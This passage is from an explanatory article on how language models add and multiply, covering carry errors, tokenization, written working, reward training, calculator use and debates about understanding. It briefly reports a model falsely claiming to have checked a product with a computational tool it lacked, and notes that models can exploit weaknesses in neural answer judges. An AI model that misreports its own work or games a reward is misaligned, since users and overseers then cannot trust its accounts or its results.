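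The other cause is misalignment, where a model adds digits from different columns. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the model shifts the second number one place to the right, the answer begins 567900. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if its first six digits matched a sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. A random wrong answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments.

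GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they reply, even when told to write just the answer. Bie and colleagues don't report whether they switched this off, so we can't tell from their results how well these models add without any working. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the error rates may not apply to those.

### How tokens change the problem

A tokenizer that groups digits in threes reduces the number of carries a model has to anticipate. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered at least 99% of three-digit sums correctly for each of the five carry patterns, because it writes all three digits of the answer at once. With six-digit numbers, it again had to anticipate carries, this time from one token to another. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds, which add up to 9, and reaches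 the thousands, which are in the token the model writes first. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply in sums of this kind.

Longer tokens leave fewer boundaries for carries to cross. A 20-digit number takes seven tokens of up to three digits, with six boundaries between them. The chance that one column is enough to decide the carry at every boundary is 0.9⁶, or 53%, compared with 13.5% for single-digit tokens. But the network then has to add groups of three digits, which is harder than adding single digits.

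Grouping digits from the left also misaligns the operands with the answer. For example, 4999 splits into 499 and 9, 5001 into 500 and 1, and their sum, 10000, into 100 and 00. The final group of each operand contains only the units, but the final group of the sum contains the tens and units. This mismatch occurs whenever the answer has one more digit than the operands. Bie and colleagues note that Singh and Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by adding separators that forced it to group digits from the right.

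GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three, so that no group of one or two digits was left over. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they were most often off by three places, the length of a full token. Gemini and Gemma, which tokenize each digit separately, were typically off by one place.

These patterns suggest that tokens affect how a model lines up the columns, but models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may make alignment easier because the model has fewer items to match, while leftover groups of digits cancel part of the benefit.

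### Why the middle of a product is hard

In a sum of two numbers, each column contains two digits and receives a carry of at most 1. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, and most of these products fall in the middle columns. If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits of the operands, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the tens digits, and so on, the running total for column *k* is

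$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The last term is the carry from the column to the right, and the units column has none. The last digit of the running total goes into the answer, and the rest carries to the next column on the left. The calculation for 592 × 392 follows.

| Column | Products of digits | Running total, with carry | Digit of the answer | Carry |
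|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten-thousands | 5×3 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The product of 392 and 592 is 232064. Finding its units digit takes one single-digit multiplication, while finding its hundreds digit takes three, plus a carry that depends on three more. If the hundreds total came to 99 instead of 100, both the hundreds and the thousands digit would be wrong.

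The first digit can also depend on every column, but an estimate is usually enough to find it. Rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with the right digit. Gambardella and colleagues think models probably use such a shortcut. In their tests, Mistral 7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99 for products of two five-digit numbers. The shortcut fails when a product is close to a power of ten. For example, 3162 × 3162 is 9,998,244, but 3163 × 3163 is 10,004,569.

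The last digit is even easier to calculate, but the models in those tests gave it a lower probability when it followed their own digits, which were often wrong, than when it followed correct ones. Models therefore get the last digit right most reliably when they write the answer in reverse or have made no earlier mistake.

### How far direct multiplication reaches

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that Dziri's team attributed the drop to the number of interactions between digits, which grows with the square of the length. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16.

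The limit has since moved only a little. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit products without reasoning, but even the most capable models still can't solve five-digit products unless they write out their working.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the decline in several models using a score they call arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two operands multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 has a load of 16, and 47 × 60 has 12. Their fitted curves imply the following accuracy for numbers without zeros.

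| Digits in the operands | Load | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 36 | 91% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 and 4 | 49 | 64% | 96% | 92% |
| 4 and 4 | 64 | 18% | 68% | 72% |
| 4 and 5 | 81 | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| 5 and 5 | 100 | under 1% | under 1% | 8% |

The models wrote widely varying amounts of text, so these figures aren't a strict test of direct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at around 360, roughly the load of two ten-digit numbers. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

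In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered each of seven multiplications correctly in all five attempts, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Here too, the answers were not direct if the models first reasoned in hidden text. The largest product is also a popular curiosity, so its answer may well have been in the training text.

### Which digits go wrong

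In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, with 0.8 to about 3 billion weights, to see which digits of the product they got wrong. Each model used greedy decoding and could produce at most ten tokens per answer, which left almost no room for written working. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Accuracy fell steeply with the size of the operands. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got these shares right:

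| Digits in the operands | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8% |

The problems in the third and fourth rows have the same total number of digits, but accuracy differs by a factor of more than four. Multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit one puts at most two digit products in any column, while the middle column of a three-by-three multiplication has three. This fits the explanation that crowded middle columns cause the difficulty, although three-by-three problems also involve one more digit product in total.

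When Qwen3.5-2B made a mistake, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. Of its wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, which suggests a faulty carry.

Its errors in the tens column followed a different pattern. Of 3,542 wrong digits there, 92.7% matched the correct digit in being odd or even, whereas random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time. The model apparently determined whether the digit was odd or even more reliably than it determined the digit itself. The dials with a period of 2 that researchers found in models doing addition could produce such errors, but Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check.

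The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68–70%, and absent in Llama and Gemma. Putting spaces between the digits split them into separate tokens for Llama, but the pattern still didn't appear. Tokenization alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, though Llama and Gemma may have made too many errors for a pattern to show.

For products of two-digit numbers, the noise formula that Wen and colleagues developed for addition predicted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. This is not surprising, because a model has to multiply the digits, add the products and estimate a carry that can be as large as 17, and mistakes in any of these steps can affect the same digit.

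### Teaching a small network to multiply

Multiplication is hard to learn even when a network trains on nothing else. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units first, so the network could calculate each carry before the digit that depends on it. This change had made addition easy to learn, but the network still got only about 1% of the products entirely right, with about 81% of the individual digits correct.

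The network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Only those four still contributed to the loss, and gradient descent kept adjusting the weights to predict them, but the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help even though a much better solution exists. A 12-layer network had the same problem.

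The researchers knew a better solution existed because a second network of the same size had learned one. Its training examples at first included written working, with partial products and running totals. The researchers then removed eight tokens of working at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 passes over the data, the network got every test product right with no written working.

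In this network, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits to multiply and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. A probe could read the running total much more accurately from the successful network than from the one that failed.

This suggested a simpler remedy. Bai and colleagues trained the original network again, without any working, but made two attention heads in its second layer also predict the running total at each digit. They added the error of these predictions to the usual loss:

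$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h}-\hat c_k\right)^2$$

Here $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head *h* for column *k*, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It already had enough layers to multiply four-digit numbers, but training it only to predict the correct digits had not led it to a method for doing so.

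The remedy works only for this task, because someone has to know which intermediate values matter. The experiment also doesn't show that larger models can't learn multiplication by ordinary training. Bai and colleagues compared models with only two to 12 layers, and they cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% after training on multiplication. An article by the University of Chicago Data Science Institute nevertheless describes the network as trapped no matter how large it becomes.

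*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is difficult for networks because the numbers are written in a line. When the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. A language model receives its numbers in a line, so it must first learn which digits belong together.

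## Written working, reward for correct answers, and calculators

A model that can't multiply two numbers directly may still find their product by writing out the steps, because each step is simpler and usually more common than the original problem.

GPT-J answered 462 when asked directly for 23 × 18. Written working can replace that question with three others:

- 20 × 18 = 360
- 3 × 18 = 54
- 360 + 54 = 414

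Apart from the zero in 20, both steps multiply a two-digit number by a single digit. There are only 810 products of a two-digit number and a digit from 1 to 9, compared with 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, so each is likely to appear more often in the training text. The model could also split 3 × 18 into 3 × 10 and 3 × 8, which would reduce the whole problem to single-digit products and short sums.

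A question can have many possible workings, and the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{w}P(w\mid\text{question})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},w)$$

Here *w* is one possible written working. The first factor is the probability that the model writes it, and the second is the probability that the model then gives this answer. The table uses invented figures for 23 × 18.

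| Working | Probability of the working | Probability of 414 after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 18 + 3 × 18 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| 23 × 20 − 23 × 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| A slip, such as 3 × 18 = 56 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| None, only a guess | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |

The total probability of a correct answer is 0.81, compared with 0.30 for a direct guess. The base-rate argument can still apply to the individual steps. The training text has to make 3 × 18 = 54 likely, but it doesn't have to contain 23 × 18.

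### Why text favours short steps

Prystawski, Li and Goodman argue in *Why think step by step?* (2023) that written working helps because closely related facts appear together in text and distantly related ones don't. They compare this to human experience, since people mostly see and hear what is near them in time and space. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model asked about that climate does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

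If *A* is the country, *B* the capital and *C* the climate, the model can combine two relationships it has learned well:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

This holds if *A* adds no information about *C* once *B* is known. Prystawski and colleagues prove that written working reduces a model's systematic error in a simple case, where variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. Under their assumptions, the best direct prediction of one variable from a distant one is a uniform guess, while working through the variables in between preserves part of the true relationship.

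They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1. Every training example showed a cluster of variables that influenced one another, and certain pairs never appeared together. For these pairs, the models estimated probabilities more accurately if they first generated values for other variables. The models generated useful intermediate variables without being told which to use, and their estimates were about as accurate as when the researchers picked the variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help, so the benefit did not come merely from writing more text.

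Written working made little difference when the examples showed nearly all the variables at once. It also made little difference when the clusters contained largely unrelated variables, because the models then had no reliable steps to combine. When two variables had appeared together in a local cluster, direct predictions were already almost perfect. The same is probably true of 7 + 5, which needs no working.

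When the models failed, their predictions were close to the overall frequency of each value, regardless of the question. GPT-4 made a similar error when it favored common numbers in counting.

Multiplication differs from these artificial worlds because a rule determines every product, so a network could in principle learn to calculate 23 × 18 without intermediate steps. But by the same argument, it might learn the steps much sooner. In one comparison, a model trained on local clusters of variables and allowed to write out its working matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables together, including the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to do as well without working.

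Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, apply similar reasoning to arithmetic. They imagine a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition. 7 × 26 is outside its training data, but the model can work out the answer in four steps that its training covers: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

### When a step is too large

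Written working helps only if the model can do every step. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small networks to write out multiplication by splitting both numbers by place value. For 84 × 32, the network writes 2400, 160, 120 and 8, then adds them in one step to get 2688. Two three-digit numbers give nine products to add in that step. The networks usually got the products and their zeros right but failed at the final sum. No version solved more than 8% of the multiplications in a small test.

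For division, the written working at first required the network to guess large parts of the answer. Kasliwal replaced this with long division, which finds one digit at a time, and also introduced the operations in order of difficulty. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose from 4.0% to 86.7%, but the smaller steps may not account for all of the gain, because Kasliwal made both changes at once. The networks still got every problem with four-digit operands wrong, because they had been trained only on shorter ones.

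### How errors add up

A model can make a mistake at each step of its written working. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. The same applies to borderline carries in long sums.

| Reliability per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
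| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore usually get the final answer wrong.

Checking can offset much of this. Suppose the model checks every step, notices a mistake with probability *c*, and then tries the step again. If it never rejects a correct step, the reliability of each step rises to

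$$p'=\frac{p}{1-c(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, this is about 0.999, and the probability of completing 200 steps correctly rises from 13% to 82%. A check is most useful when it doesn't repeat the original calculation, since a model that gets 3 × 18 wrong will probably get it wrong again. Dividing 414 by 18 to get 23 is a better check of 23 × 18 than repeating the multiplication.

Mistakes may also depend on one another. In the running totals that Sinha and colleagues studied, earlier errors made new ones more likely, except in models trained to write long working. Zhang, Dong and colleagues prove that the extra error from wrong intermediate answers can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. The outcome depends on how strongly an error in one answer changes the questions and answers that follow. For example, an error of 2 in a partial product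 changes the final sum by 2, but if a later step multiplies that partial product by ten, the error becomes 20.

### Training on correctness instead of text

Models learn to write and check long working mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes complete answers to a set of questions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

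$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is a response that the model itself writes, *r* is the reward, and 𝔼 denotes an average. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward for a question is the probability that the model answers it correctly.

Cross-entropy, by contrast, depends on the share of each answer in the text. The table adds the average reward to the earlier example, in which the text gives the right answer 40% of the time.

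| Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.71 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 2.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 3.46 | 0.90 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

Pretraining on this text pulls the probability of the correct answer towards 0.40, while reward training pushes it towards 1. Reward training does this even when a popular mistake outnumbers the correct answer in the text, because the mistake gets no reward.

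Human text still affects where this process starts. Training can reward only answers that the model sometimes writes. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of 16 attempts will be correct 56% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this happens less than 2% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from the question. Written working also helps, since it can make correct answers frequent enough to be rewarded.

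DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an experiment that relied on this kind of training alone. The company started from a base model and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic without showing it any examples of human reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses to each question. Training then compared each reward *rᵢ* with those of the rest of the group:

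$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of responses with positive values and lowers that of the others. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

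The reward covered the final answer and the format of the response, but not the reasoning. During training, the model wrote longer working, checked its results more often and tried alternative methods. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote among several answers. DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to check the final answers in mathematics because models can learn to exploit weaknesses in a neural network that judges their answers. But even a perfect check of the final answer can reward faulty working if two mistakes cancel out.

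### What the model keeps from its base version

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this implies when every response is simply right or wrong. If *a(y)* is the base model's probability for a response and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

$$p(y)\propto a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

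The reward thus multiplies the probability of each correct response, relative to any wrong one, by *e* to the power 1/β. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and one common wrong answer 0.45. With β = 0.2, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.99. Lowering the temperature would instead favour the common wrong answer.

As β approaches zero, this ideal distribution becomes the base model's distribution with the wrong responses removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. If the base model was three times as likely to reach the correct answer by splitting 23 into 20 + 3 as by using 23 × 20 − 23 × 2, that ratio stays the same.

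Real training can depart from this ideal. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the same correct working gets the same reward as one that varies its working. Even with a penalty, a network that can't represent the ideal distribution may concentrate on a few reliable responses. Dymetman cites evidence that reward-trained models are right more often on a single attempt but may solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts. This suggests that reward training may mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding many new ones.

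*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) supports part of this view. In models with 3 billion weights, favouring the base model's own likely responses during use could compete with reward training. But training a model to prefer those responses was highly unstable, so a reward for correctness provides guidance that likelihood alone doesn't.

### The same model before and after reward training

Olmo 3's developers published a copy of the model after each of these stages, so researchers can see how each one affects addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), Niall Dalton tested three successive copies of a version with 7 billion weights. The first had been trained on example responses, the second also on preferences between responses, and the third also on rewards for correct answers.

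Each copy received 384 sums of two, four or six digits, once with a request for the answer only and once with a request for working. The table includes only sums for which a copy finished both responses.

| Latest stage of training | Sums compared | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preferences | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Rewards | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

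Only the reward-trained copy improved by a statistically significant amount, 6.2 percentage points. The rows are hard to compare, though, because the reward-trained copy sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer. It finished both responses for only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums, so its score leaves out many of the hardest problems.

Dalton therefore also compared the first and third copies on the 290 sums that both had finished. Without working, the first copy got 86.6% right and the third got 86.9%. With working, they got 89.0% and 93.1%. The gain from working was 3.8 points larger for the third copy, which was trained with reward, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 9.7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

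A second experiment gives better evidence that the working itself improved. Dalton took the working that each copy had written for 77 sums and gave it to the other copies to supply the final answer. All three copies were more accurate with working from the reward-trained one. Given the same working, they did about equally well. Reward training seems to have changed the working the model wrote more than its ability to use working. In some cases, the receiving copy may have just repeated a total already in the working.

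Probes could read the network's internal carries about equally well in the first and third copies. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry inside the network, the answer rarely changed as expected. The more successful of two methods for swapping activity between sums produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases for the reward-trained copy and 1.6% for the first, and the other method never did. These experiments didn't find a part of the network that controlled the carries.

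Dalton also blocked the reward-trained copy's access to parts of its own working. Hiding the sentence that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random sentence. Hiding both that sentence and the one before it, which had usually produced the carry, did significantly more damage than hiding a random pair. The model could apparently recover a missing carry from the neighbouring text. Hiding the pair also disturbed other digits, so losing the carry can't account for all the damage.

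Olmo 3 still depended on familiar notation after reward training. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% when the answer had to start with the units digit, and to 56.3% when bars separated the digits of the operands. These tests used different sums, but the drops are large. Writing the units digit first had made addition easier for small networks trained on that format, but Olmo 3 had presumably seen little of it.

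### Handing the calculation to a program

A model with access to a calculator can use it to multiply instead of working out the product itself. For 592 × 392, the model writes an instruction such as `592 * 392` in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software pauses the model, runs the calculation and adds the result, 232064, to the text. When the model resumes, 232064 is by far the most likely answer because it appears in the context.

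The model still has to predict the right instruction, by choosing the operation and copying the numbers correctly. Longer numbers are harder to copy, but the difficulty grows much more slowly than it does for multiplying. A product of two 50-digit numbers involves 2,500 single-digit products but only 100 digits to copy. If a model had a 0.9999 probability of copying each digit correctly, it would copy all 100 correctly about 99% of the time. This fits the tests by Bie and colleagues, in which only the system that could run code stayed accurate on very long sums.

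Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, tried this method on multiplication and report that it often had a 100% success rate on simple tasks, but that models had trouble when one call depended on the result of another. They also note that outside services add delays and can expose private data, and that the model doesn't learn to carry out the procedure itself.

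A model can also claim to have used a calculator it doesn't have. In the informal check *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have verified a product with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist. Such a sentence is a plausible continuation of a careful solution, whether or not any program has run.

That check also gives a rough measure of current accuracy. In June 2026, the three top models got all 35 answers right, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. The sample is small, with five attempts at each product. A model that solved the largest product 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all five attempts right.

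In May 2025, no model passed the test with the largest product, but the scoring program had rounded the correct result, 121,932,631,112,635,269, so it may have marked an exact answer wrong. The earlier run is more useful for its examples of working. OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied by 8,901,234 by treating it as 9,000,000 − 98,766, much as 23 × 18 can be split into 20 × 18 plus 3 × 18.

### Proofs that nobody had written

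In 2026, AI systems also answered questions whose solutions could not have been in any training text. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

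The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, both definitions combine about 2.4 quintillion products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs far fewer operations. As Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains, Anthropic's proof establishes that the permanent of a table with *n* rows needs at least

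$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

operations, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰⁰, can be written as 2 to the power of a constant times log *n*. The exponent in the bound eventually exceeds any such constant multiple, so no method whose cost is a fixed power of *n* can work for all tables.

Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed directly at this problem. Like a long multiplication, the proofs combine familiar steps into a result nobody had written down. Lean accepts such a proof if each step follows from the previous ones, even if the whole is unusual.

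Someone using the base-rate argument could have predicted the statement "VP ≠ VNP", since experts had long conjectured it, but not the proof. They would have reached the wrong conclusion about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem can't be solved in much less than exponential time. Many papers had assumed it was true, but Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted it.

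## What a correct answer shows about a model's competence

The base-rate argument addresses why training favoured 12 as the answer to "7 + 5 =", but not how the network produces it. The network could be using a stored list, a collection of partial rules or a full procedure for addition, since each would give 12 a high probability.

People often confuse whether a model can add with whether it understands addition. Some infer that a program trained to predict text can't really be adding, while others infer that a program that gets sums right must understand addition.

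### The training task and the process

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on his site Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against inferring how a model works from the task it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he calls this an oversimplification. Similarly, training a network to predict tokens shapes it, but we can't tell what the network computes just from knowing that it was trained this way.

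His main example is a next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents quantities, such as the running character count, as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space. It compares these quantities by rotating the curves, a method that the training task does not specify.

This removes an objection to the idea that models add, but it doesn't show that they do. Next-token training also produces networks that recite passages word for word, so researchers have to investigate separately how a model produced a particular sum. The training task can also affect how well models perform. McCoy and colleagues found that models did worse on rare versions of a task, but claimed only that such versions are harder for models, not impossible.

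The writer Ted Chiang reached a more sceptical conclusion. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares language models to image files that save space by discarding detail. Chiang imagines compressing a file of a million worked sums. The most compact version would probably come from working out the principles of arithmetic and writing a calculator program, which could also solve sums not in the file.

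Chiang thought GPT-3 had not done this, and called its arithmetic "a superficial approximation of the real thing". He accepted that it wasn't simply memorising, since most of the sums it got right do not appear on the web. But its accuracy fell steeply on longer numbers, and its mistakes suggested to him that it didn't carry the 1.

Chiang was right that GPT-3 had no reliable general method, but his point about carrying goes too far, because GPT-3 got most of the carries in short sums right. He also leaves little room for anything between simple memorisation and the principles of arithmetic, such as the partial rules that researchers later found inside several models. Newer models can add much longer numbers than GPT-3 could, although they still make carrying mistakes.

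### Bender and Koller's prediction

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a stronger claim, about what training on text could ever achieve. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

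$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A system trained only to predict strings never encounters *I*. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn *M*, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict one person's replies well enough to impersonate that person in small talk. Then a bear chases the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

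Bender and Koller also tested arithmetic by having GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

Five random completions are a weak test, even of GPT-2. A model that gave "eight" a probability of 0.30 might well rank it first, yet five random completions would all miss it 17% of the time. The phrase also resembles a line from a story more than one from a worksheet, and most of the completions continued it as fiction or conversation.

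Bender and Koller's prediction about all pure language models failed within the year. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, reliably solved short sums when the prompt contained solved examples, and the much smaller GPT-J later solved most of them too. Current chatbots are less relevant to this claim because they are also trained with rewards for correct answers, which give them information that plain text doesn't. Bender and Koller explicitly exclude systems whose training data label how pieces of text relate in meaning.

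Bender and Koller's wider argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because a model could produce the string "12" without linking it to a dozen eggs. They write that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages became as good as those trained on matched translations, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could say the same about addition. But the more abilities they say don't require understanding, the less their claim about meaning helps predict what models will be unable to do.

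Arithmetic is also unusually easy to learn from text. Bender and Koller concede that a model trained on Java programs might learn what the programs do, because published code includes unit tests, which give the correct output for a given input. They add that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise those tests. Written sums also pair a question with its answer, and GPT-3 learned from them without being equipped to recognise them. Text contains nothing comparable for sticks and bears, so success at sums is weak evidence about what the octopus could learn.

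### How much a correct answer counts

A correct answer is evidence for a procedure only if a model without one would probably have got the answer wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two explanations of a model's success, a stored list and a procedure,

$$\frac{P(\text{procedure}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{list}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{procedure})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{list})}\times\frac{P(\text{procedure})}{P(\text{list})}$$

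The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours a procedure over a list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a procedure gives the right answer 99% of the time. A list does equally well on frequent sums but gets only 2% of rare ones right, because it contains a few of them and some guesses are lucky.

| Result | Probability with a list | Probability with a procedure | Likelihood ratio |
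|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent sum, correct | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Rare sum, correct | 2% | 99% | about 50 |
| Rare sum, wrong | 98% | 1% | about 1/100 |

Someone who is 10% confident that the model has a procedure should still be 10% confident after it correctly answers 7 + 5 and a thousand other frequent sums. One correct answer to a rare sum should raise that confidence to 85%, and a second should raise it to 99.6%, if the list's chances of giving the right answers to the two sums are independent.

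Even many correct answers to easy problems don't show that a model has a general skill, because a model without the skill would have answered them correctly too.

In the last row, a single failure favours a list so strongly only because the imagined procedure almost never fails. If the procedure is right 80% of the time, a failure has a ratio of 20 to 98, or about 1/5, while a success still has a ratio of 40. Getting eight of ten rare sums right then favours an unreliable procedure over a list by a factor of more than 200 billion. People who infer from one odd mistake that a model can't calculate at all are comparing the list only with a perfect procedure.

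A sum that is rare in the training data can still be a poor test of addition. In 231 + 124, no column produces a carry, so a system that adds each column and ignores carries will get it right. A correct answer is evidence that the model isn't relying on a memorized list of complete answers, but it is equally likely whether the model does full addition or ignores carries. Choosing a useful test therefore requires some idea of what else the model might be doing.

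### New numbers in school problems

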